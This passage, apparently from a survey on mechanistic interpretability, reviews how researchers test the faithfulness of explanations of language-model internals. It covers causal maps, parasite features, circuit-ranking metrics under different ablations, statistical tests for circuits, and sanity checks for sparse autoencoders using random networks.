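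In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) looked for such a connection in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They used rotation maps to locate an algorithm's variables on ordinary prompts, then changed the prompts and tried to predict which ones the model would get wrong. In one task, the model had to decide whether a price lies between two others, and the changed prompts gave the prices in another currency.

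Their best method, counterfactual simulation, works as follows:

1. Run the model on the new prompt and record the coordinates that hold the variable.
2. Copy them into the runs on a sample of ordinary prompts that the model answers correctly.
3. Count how often the output is the one the algorithm predicts.

A low count suggests the new prompt did not set the variable properly, so the model's answer is probably wrong. Huang and colleagues measured success by the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. The table compares the method with the model's own confidence and with a classifier trained on the activations at the last token of the prompt.

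| Change to the prompts | Confidence | Classifier | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices in another currency | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Names from another language (indirect object identification) | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Longer prompts (an instruction-following task) | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Counterfactual simulation was best on eight of the ten changes in the study, and its average was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. This is good evidence that variables with a causal role are more informative about unfamiliar inputs than other features are. It is less direct evidence about false explanations, because earlier research had already supported every algorithm in the study.

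Huang and colleagues also compared different maps for the same variable. Maps with a higher interchange intervention accuracy generally predicted the model's mistakes better, but once the accuracy was close to 1, further increases brought no improvement. Some variables in early layers had a near-perfect accuracy and still predicted mistakes poorly, probably because the model computes them correctly whether or not its final answer is correct. The researchers suggest choosing between maps with similar accuracy by how well they predict the model's mistakes.

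However, a true explanation can fail on new inputs if it is only meant to cover a narrow set of inputs. The pairwise explanation is true of the equality network on binary inputs but wrong about some fractional ones. Similarly, a correct account of the mechanism in a network that has memorised its training examples would predict nothing about new cases. Success on new inputs also doesn't rule out every false explanation. In the equality network, the difference H1 − H2 has no effect on the output for any input, so no new inputs would provide evidence against the rival explanation's claim about that difference.

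### Pathways that the network uses

Even a linear map can connect unrelated parts of a network. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. In their thought experiment, a language model normally continues "The key next to the counter" with "is" and "The keys next to the counter" with "are". Someone then adds a neuron that records the gender of the sentence's subject. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the model's outputs stay the same, but a map can make it look as if gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural.

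Let *g* be the activation of the added neuron, which is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman". Let *n* be the activation along a direction that controls the verb, where a negative value gives "is" and a positive one gives "are". Both nouns are singular, so *n* is −1 for each. The map uses *g* and *n* − *g* as its coordinates.

| | *g* | *n* | *n* − *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, "The man" | −1 | −1 | 0 |
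| Source, "The woman" | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Base with *g* from the source | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The swap replaces the first coordinate and keeps the second at 0. When *g* becomes 1, *n* must also become 1 to keep the difference at 0, and the model continues with "are". The added neuron supplied the information and the other direction produced the effect, though nothing in the model connects them.

A parasite feature needs one direction that separates two groups of inputs and another that steers the output. Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can join the two directions if the groups are far enough apart and each is tightly clustered. They prove a similar theorem for rotations under stricter conditions.

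They then found parasite features in real models. In Pythia-1B, they trained a map under which the subject's gender controls the number of the verb. Nobody would propose this as an explanation, and it fails on ordinary sentences, because the model does not put a plural verb after "The woman". The other case, a variable for the carry in addition, is more worrying because the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark had suggested it as a real mechanism. A person adding 27 and 64 carries 1, because the ones digits sum to 11, and gets 91. Adding 18 and 11 involves no carry. If a model has a carry variable, copying it from the second problem into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81.

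Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers almost perfectly, but researchers could not find a variable for the carry using rotations alone. Sutter and colleagues added a linear transformation of just two of the rotated coordinates, and swapping the variable's value between prompts then worked well. To find out why, they set those two coordinates to many different values and recorded how the answers changed. Problems with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal of the plane, but the answers changed by 10 along the other diagonal. They ran into no such mismatch with subject number (singular or plural) in Pythia-1B, which they regard as a genuine variable. There, the prompts lay in the regions that produce their own outputs.

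Removing the plane from Llama's activations lowered its addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at 99.12% on average. This small drop is not conclusive, because language models sometimes compensate for missing components. The researchers could also link the carry information to changes other than 10, which makes little sense if the model uses this plane to carry. The results don't rule out a carry variable elsewhere in Llama, perhaps in non-linear form.

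Sutter and colleagues want researchers to keep using flexible maps, since simple ones may miss real variables, but to check whether a successful map relies on a parasitic connection before treating its accuracy as evidence. Makelov and colleagues (2024) objected to maps that exploit directions with no effect on the output, and Wu and colleagues (2024) answered that a genuine variable may include such directions. The equality network supports Wu and colleagues. The pairwise explanation places B1 in H1 and H2, and swapping these units changes their difference as well as their sum. Later layers ignore the difference, so a strict rule against unused pathways would reject a true explanation.

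*Parasite Features* makes a narrower objection, to maps that join two causally unrelated directions. Sutter and colleagues admit that "causally unrelated" is hard to define for a neural network. They offer two signs: the directions concern unrelated things, such as gender and number, or they do not interact in the model's computation. Checking the second requires some knowledge of the mechanism, which the explanation was supposed to provide. Ablation partly avoids this problem because it does not depend on the map's success at swaps.

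It would not refute the rival explanation of the equality network, because the rival's proponent agrees that ablating H1 − H2 changes nothing. Refuting the rival requires swapping H1 + H2 on its own, which changes the answer for half of the 256 combinations of base and source. Someone who claims that a network ignores certain information should therefore have to show this for every part of the network that carries that information.

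### Stating what the evidence leaves open

None of these restrictions separates all true explanations from all false ones. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, propose that researchers who make a claim about a network's internals should state three things:

- the estimand, which is the exact quantity they are trying to measure;
- the intervention class, which is the set of changes to the network that they allow;
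- the equivalence class, which is the set of explanations that their evidence cannot tell apart.

In the addition example, the estimand is the share of swaps after which the answer changes as predicted. The intervention class consists of swaps of one coordinate between problems that the model solves correctly. The equivalence class contains at least two explanations. The first is that Llama uses this coordinate to carry, and the second is that the map joins unused information about the carry to a direction that shifts the answer by 10. Ablating the plane could provide evidence for the second explanation because it goes beyond the original intervention class. Joshi and colleagues compare the situation to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which can be distinguished with a magnet but not by looking at them or weighing them.

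They also borrow the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between three levels of causal question. For a model that refuses harmful requests, the three questions are whether some activations correlate with refusal, whether changing them changes how often the model refuses, and whether changing them would have made it refuse a particular request that it granted. Evidence at one level does not establish a claim at the next. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that readers could take about half to assert more than the evidence supports. Few of the papers stated exactly what they were estimating, so the annotators had to judge the claims by verbs such as "encodes", which some writers may use only out of habit. The figure is therefore better evidence of how papers word their claims than of how many findings are wrong.

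Stating the equivalence class does not establish how small it needs to be, and researchers disagree about whether that depends on the explanation's purpose. Geiger and colleagues think it does. They suggest that when the aim is to predict a system's behaviour in new situations, the right class of maps may differ between brains and artificial networks and between tasks. Joshi and colleagues partly agree. In their view, finding the group of coordinates that holds several related concepts may be enough to steer a model's behaviour, but editing a single piece of knowledge requires separating those concepts. Méloux and colleagues also consider it reasonable to stop requiring a unique explanation if several explanations allow people to predict and control the network.

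On the opposing view, usefulness cannot make an explanation faithful. Sutter and colleagues regard parasite features as inherently unfaithful, however well they control the output. Joshi and colleagues also reject a purely pragmatic standard. They argue that success on a test task supports predictions about other situations only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test but fail later.

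The purpose of an explanation can reasonably determine which question to ask about a network, and so which explanations are worth distinguishing. Once the question is fixed, the network's mechanism determines the answer. Someone who only wants to turn 91 into 81 can use the parasitic carry variable without caring how Llama adds. But if Llama relied on that variable, removing it should cause frequent addition mistakes, and it caused very few.

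## Testing the metrics against known mechanisms and deliberate rivals

Researchers can test a metric in much the same way as they test an explanation. They take a network whose mechanism they know, write down the true explanation and some false rivals, and see which gets the higher score. Two numbers summarise the outcome:

discrimination rate = (pairs in which the true explanation scores higher) / (all pairs of a true explanation and a false rival)

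margin = (score of the true explanation − average of the null distribution) / (standard deviation of the null distribution)

The null distribution is the spread of scores among explanations picked without knowing the mechanism. Ties lower the discrimination rate because a metric that gives two explanations the same score does not distinguish them.

### One true explanation and three rivals

The pairwise explanation, which is true of the equality network, can be scored against three false rivals. In the "unused pair" rival, nothing uses D1. The "both equal" rival answers "same" only if both pairs are equal. In the "exact values" rival, H1 and H2 record *x*1 and *x*2 themselves. In the table's interchange interventions, H1 and H2 take their values from the source.

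| Explanation | Agreement of outputs | Interchange intervention accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise (true) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Unused pair | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Both equal | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Exact values | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Agreement of outputs ranks the true explanation above one rival out of three, and interchange intervention accuracy ranks it above two.

To construct a null distribution, suppose that someone knows the variables B1 and B2 but guesses how the network combines them. Each of the four combinations of B1 and B2 has two possible answers, so there are 16 possible rules. On both metrics, a rule's score is the share of the four combinations it gets right. One rule scores 0, four score 0.25, six score 0.5, four score 0.75, and only the correct one scores 1. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so the true explanation has a margin of 2 on both metrics, even though only one of them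 can reject the "unused pair" rival.

The discrimination rate depends just as much on the choice of rivals. Adding the other 14 wrong rules to the three rivals raises it from 33% to 88% for agreement of outputs, and from 67% to 94% for interchange intervention accuracy, but only because the new rivals are easy to reject.

### Where known mechanisms come from

The equality network is too small to represent much, so researchers use two kinds of larger network with known mechanisms. In 2023, Lindner and colleagues introduced Tracr, a compiler that turns a program into transformer weights that carry it out. The program is written in RASP, a small language whose operations match what a transformer can do. The tiny compiled transformer that Miller and colleagues tested came from Tracr.

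InterpBench (Gupta et al., 2024) is a collection of networks trained to implement known circuits. Training adjusts the weights until interchange interventions on the circuit have the effects expected from a chosen algorithm and interventions outside it have no effect. The resulting weights resemble those of an ordinary network more closely than compiled weights do. However, metrics based on interchange interventions have an advantage on these networks because the training used the same kind of intervention.

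Even a known circuit must be converted into a form the metric can score. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, wanted to score InterpBench circuits connection by connection, but the benchmark runs them part by part. For one task, the listed circuit has 30 connections, but reproducing all of its parts' outputs takes 587. Scoring only the 30 could have made a true circuit look unfaithful because the list left out connections it needed.

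A metric that fails on networks with known mechanisms is unlikely to be reliable on ordinary ones, where parts often serve several tasks and can substitute for one another. Success is weaker evidence than failure, because an ordinary network may have no clear boundary between a circuit and the rest of the network.

### Equal-sized circuits in the wrong order

Geng and colleagues asked whether a faithfulness score can rank a circuit above another of the same size that reproduces the network's behaviour better. They used ten InterpBench tasks and four tasks in pretrained language models with published circuits. In these four, the model has to:

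- name the right person (indirect object identification);
- complete a year so that it is later than an earlier one ("greater-than");
- name the next argument in the documentation of a Python function ("docstring");
- spell out an acronym.

Each rival was the known or published circuit (the reference) with some parts removed and the same number added from outside it. Either a single part or about 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% or 75% of the reference was replaced, usually with 30 random versions at each size. No search method was involved, so any wrong ranking had to come from the evaluation.

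Each circuit received two scores. Its faithfulness *F* was the KL divergence from the network on 100 prompts, with the sign reversed so that higher is better. They calculated *F* with resample, mean and zero ablation. Its held-out behaviour *Q* was the share of answers that agreed with the network's on 100 other prompts, always with resample ablation. (For greater-than, *Q* was the share of years that were late enough.) They call a pair misranked if

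*Q*(better) > *Q*(worse) but *F*(worse) > *F*(better)

and count ties as pairs that are not misranked. A low misranking rate can therefore hide many ties, and the discrimination rate cannot be recovered from it.

The table gives misranking rates for pairs made up of the reference and an edited rival. Each cell shows the rate for KL divergence before the slash and the rate for logit difference after it.

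| Task | Resample ablation | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 4.4% / 2.2% | 33.9% / 5.0% | 3.9% / 78.9% |
| Greater-than | 1.7% / 6.1% | 1.7% / 7.8% | 55.6% / 9.4% |
| Docstring | 8.7% / 8.0% | 14.0% / 14.7% | 29.3% / 21.3% |
| Acronym | 5.8% / 1.7% | 15.8% / 4.2% | 5.8% / 12.5% |

On indirect object identification, KL divergence misranked 33.9% of these pairs with mean ablation and only 3.9% with zero ablation. This doesn't make zero ablation preferable, because it was far worse on greater-than, and even on indirect object identification the order reverses when the logit difference is used instead of KL divergence. This logit difference is the circuit's own, so, like the recovered share, it gives higher scores to circuits that overshoot.

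Resample ablation had the lowest rates overall, but it had an advantage because *Q* also uses resample ablation. *F* with resample ablation differs from *Q* only in the measure and the prompts, while *F* with mean or zero ablation also differs in the ablation method.

The misrankings also differ in how much *Q* one would lose by choosing the circuit with the higher *F*. The table shows this loss for pairs of edited rivals on the four language-model tasks.

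| Ablation | Misranked pairs | Median loss (percentage points) | Pairs that lose at least 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resample | 2,879 | 1.0 | 12% |
| Mean | 7,824 | 3.0 | 38% |
| Zero | 16,234 | 14.1 | 65% |

Each test prompt had three runs, each with a different replacement, so on a task with one answer per prompt, a loss of one point is three runs out of 300. Many of the misrankings under resample ablation may therefore be noise, but the large losses under zero ablation cannot be noise. In one InterpBench task, zero ablation misranked 72% of the pairs that included the known mechanism, and the rivals that scored above the mechanism had a *Q* 61 points lower on average.

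Rivals close to the reference can be the hardest to reject. On indirect object identification with mean ablation, KL divergence misranked 25 of the 30 pairs in which the rival had 5% of its connections replaced, but none of the 60 in which at least half were replaced. Testing only very different rivals would not have revealed the problem.

Geng and colleagues found the same failure among circuits produced by four automatic search methods. On the language-model tasks with resample ablation, KL divergence misranked between 13.2% and 24.4% of the pairs from each method. The median loss was 0.67 points, and only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs lost 5 points or more. With the four methods combined, KL divergence misranked 18.0% of pairs on the language-model tasks and 8.7% on InterpBench, both under resample ablation. The two sets also differ in tasks and candidate circuits, so it is unclear how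 much of the gap comes from the InterpBench networks being artificial.

### Restoring signals to find the cause

Geng and colleagues suspected that ablation changes the conditions under which the circuit works, an effect they call context distortion. The parts inside the circuit still compute, but on replaced inputs, and one circuit may tolerate these inputs better than another for reasons unrelated to the network's normal operation.

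To test it, they selected 100 pairs from the search results. Each pair had a difference in *Q* of at least half a point and was misranked on both sets of prompts. They then restored the network's original signals on some of the connections outside the circuits, left the circuits and the other replacements unchanged, and recalculated *F*. For each pair, they tried up to ten random selections at each of five sizes, from about 80% of the eligible groups of connections down to 5%. A selection counted as a repair only if it corrected the ranking on both the original and the held-out prompts.

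Geng and colleagues found a repair for 96 of the 100 pairs. In 60 cases, a selection at the 5% level was enough, typically 17 connections into a single component. This is good evidence that the replaced signals contributed to the wrong rankings, since nothing else changed. But with up to 50 attempts per pair, some repairs could be luck, and the evidence would be weaker if similar restorations also often overturned correct rankings. They also warn that restored signals may supply information that the circuit would not have computed, so they do not propose restoration as a new metric.

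A more basic limit is that *Q* measures behaviour, as they acknowledge. In one of their InterpBench tasks, the known circuit agreed with the network on 97.78% of held-out answers, while 30 different circuits of the same size from one search method averaged 100%. *Q* therefore ranks the known mechanism below circuits that differ from it. The study shows that *F* often fails to predict another behavioural score, which is a serious defect in a metric for choosing circuits. It does not measure how often *F* ranks a true mechanism above a false one.

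### Null hypotheses about circuits

A statistical test can determine whether a circuit's score is better than chance, once someone has specified what chance means. Shi and colleagues wrote three strict tests, each with a null hypothesis, which is the assumption that the test tries to reject:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit is about as likely as not to do better than the network (between 40% and 60% of the time).
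- Independence: after removal of the circuit, how well the rest of the network does on a prompt is unrelated to how well the full network does.
- Minimality: removing any connection from the circuit matters more than removing a connection from a random path that the researchers added, at least 90% of the time.

In these three tests, the null hypothesis describes an ideal circuit, so a circuit passes if the data do not reject that hypothesis. Shi and colleagues applied the tests to two Tracr circuits and four published circuits found in trained transformers. One of the published circuits performs induction: it continues a sequence that occurred earlier in the text.

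| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Tracr circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| Indirect object identification | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The docstring circuit passes minimality in the paper's main results, but an appendix states that only the induction and Tracr circuits pass and that fewer than half of the docstring circuit's connections are significant. The Tracr circuits pass equivalence by design, but the test cannot be run on them because they perform identically to their networks, so neither ever does better.

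The trained circuits failed equivalence by a wide margin. The circuit for indirect object identification did better than the network on 24% of prompts, and the other three did better on 10% or fewer. But the test records only which of the two did better, not by how much. A circuit that is always slightly worse fails, while one that doubles the network's logit difference on half of the prompts and loses it on the rest passes. Too little data also makes a pass more likely, because the test is then less likely to reject the null hypothesis. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often circuits pass for this reason.

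Shi and colleagues added two more flexible tests. The null hypothesis in each is that the circuit is not special, and a circuit passes if the test rejects that hypothesis. In the sufficiency test, the circuit has to be more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits, which they build by adding random paths from input to output. The circuits for indirect object identification and greater-than passed even against random circuits with 90% of the model's connections. However, a random circuit may fail because it lacks a single essential connection. When they instead removed the least important connections from the published circuits, they could delete about half of the greater-than circuit and a fifth of the circuit for indirect object identification with little effect on faithfulness.

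A circuit passes the partial necessity test if removing it does more damage than removing a random circuit. All four trained circuits passed when the random circuits came from the rest of the network, and all but the docstring circuit passed when they came from the whole network. Oddly, removing the circuit for indirect object identification or greater-than did more damage than removing the entire model when the removed components' activations were replaced with those from corrupted prompts. This did not happen with zero ablation, and Shi and colleagues concluded that the damage from removal is not enough to judge a circuit.

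### Features of networks that have learned nothing

Another way to build a rival is to change the network and keep the explanation method the same. If a method finds equally good explanations in a network with random weights, its scores cannot show that a trained network has learned anything. Adebayo and colleagues used this check on heat maps, and *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied it to sparse autoencoders.

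They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several altered versions of each:

- the model before any training;
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size;
- the same, but keeping the trained vectors that represent each token;
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's vector, as a control that should score no better than chance.

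A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model then read each description and texts with some tokens marked, and judged whether the marked tokens activate the feature. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped across layers, while the control stayed near chance. The random-weight model's reconstruction scores were also closer to the trained model's than to the control's.

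These high scores may be correct. A random network still gives each token its own activation pattern, so a feature may fire only on the word "stop", and a description that says so would be true. However, a high score does not show that the network learned the feature. Heap and colleagues make a similar point, and say their result does not imply that autoencoders find nothing of interest in trained models.

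They did find that trained and random models differed in the entropy of each feature's activation over tokens, which is low if the feature fires on one or a few tokens and high if it fires on many. In trained models the entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers hold more abstract features, while in the random models it generally stayed lower. However, entropy alone cannot identify learned features, because it was also high in the noise control.

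Earlier studies had reached more favourable conclusions. Bricken and colleagues (2023) found that description scores separated trained one-layer transformers from random ones, and Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found that autoencoders extracted much more structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues also saw lower scores for random weights in their smallest models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. They suggest that chess differs from language because most words and topics are rare in text, and so suit a sparse description even before any learning, whereas useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, are not necessarily rare.

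Later work suggests the problem depends on the method and on what one measures. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also reports high description scores for a random GPT-2, but retraining the autoencoder from a different random start did not produce the same features. The paper therefore proposes reproducibility as an additional check. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features directly in a model's dimensions instead of training an autoencoder. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, its scores fell from 0.801 to 0.608 when random weights replaced the trained ones in one model, and by similar amounts in two others. In two of the three random models, none of the 175 features tested reached the paper's threshold of 0.75; in the third, 11 did.

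### Random parts in the explanation

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network and randomised part of the explanation instead. An autoencoder has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which gives each feature a direction in the activations. They froze one or the other at random values and trained the rest. In a milder version, the decoder directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

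The mild version nearly matched fully trained autoencoders. In one comparison it explained 79% of the variance, against 85% for the fully trained ones, and in another its descriptions scored 0.88, against 0.90. It did as well or better when the researchers edited one fact, such as the country Paris is in, while trying to leave other facts about Paris unchanged.

These features are only partly random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of about 0.6 to a real feature, while two random directions in the 2,304-dimensional activations of Gemma-2-2B, one of the models, typically have a cosine of about 0.02. When the directions were completely frozen, the variance explained dropped to 58% and the editing score dropped to between 0.57 and 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the trained version. Reconstruction and editing can therefore detect fully random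 directions. A third test, which predicts a concept such as sentiment from a single feature, failed to detect them. The frozen and trained versions both scored 0.70 at one setting, perhaps because some of the tens of thousands of features will match any concept by chance.

Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations by adding together a few features at a time from a known set of 3,200, some much rarer than others. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, while the fourth recovered 43%, almost all of them common. Autoencoders with the same reconstruction score thus differed greatly in how many true features they recovered. The artificial features occurred independently of one another, unlike real ones. This should have made the task easier, so the failure is more telling.

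### Which rival exposes which error

| Rival | Error it can expose | Error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random circuit or features | The score is no better than an arbitrary choice of parts would get | A mostly correct explanation has some wrong or unnecessary parts |
| Edited version of the reference | The metric scores a damaged circuit above the original | The parts are right, but the account of what they compute is wrong |
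| Untrained network | The score comes from the input text or the network's design, not from learning | The network has learned something, but not what the explanation claims |
| Same outputs by another route | The metric cannot tell two methods apart when they give the same answers | Both explanations make the same mistake |

The last kind is closest to the question of explanatory faithfulness, and the circuit studies provide the least evidence about it. Geng and colleagues treat two circuits with the same *Q* as tied, so no choice between them can count as a misranking. Shi and colleagues compare sets of connections without examining what the connections compute. One could fill this gap by writing two programs for the same task, compiling both with Tracr and scoring each program as an explanation of each network. A discriminating metric would give each program a higher score on the network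 compiled from it. Sun and Toneva's networks that sort or count come close to this design, though their measure compares networks rather than explanations.

A discriminating evaluation therefore has to report more than a score:

- how the researchers know that the reference is true, independently of the metric they are testing;
- how they made the rivals, how close these are to the reference, and whether they match it in size;
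- the discrimination rate for each kind of rival, with ties counted separately;
- the margin over a stated null distribution, and how much scores vary across prompts and training runs;
- whether the ranking survives a change of ablation or measure, and holds on inputs not used to choose the explanation.

A metric cannot rank autoencoder designs if its scores vary as much between training runs of the same design as between designs. To check for this, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) trains each of four designs from three random starts. The paper also scores the autoencoders at several points during training, which can reveal a metric whose scores get worse as the autoencoder learns.
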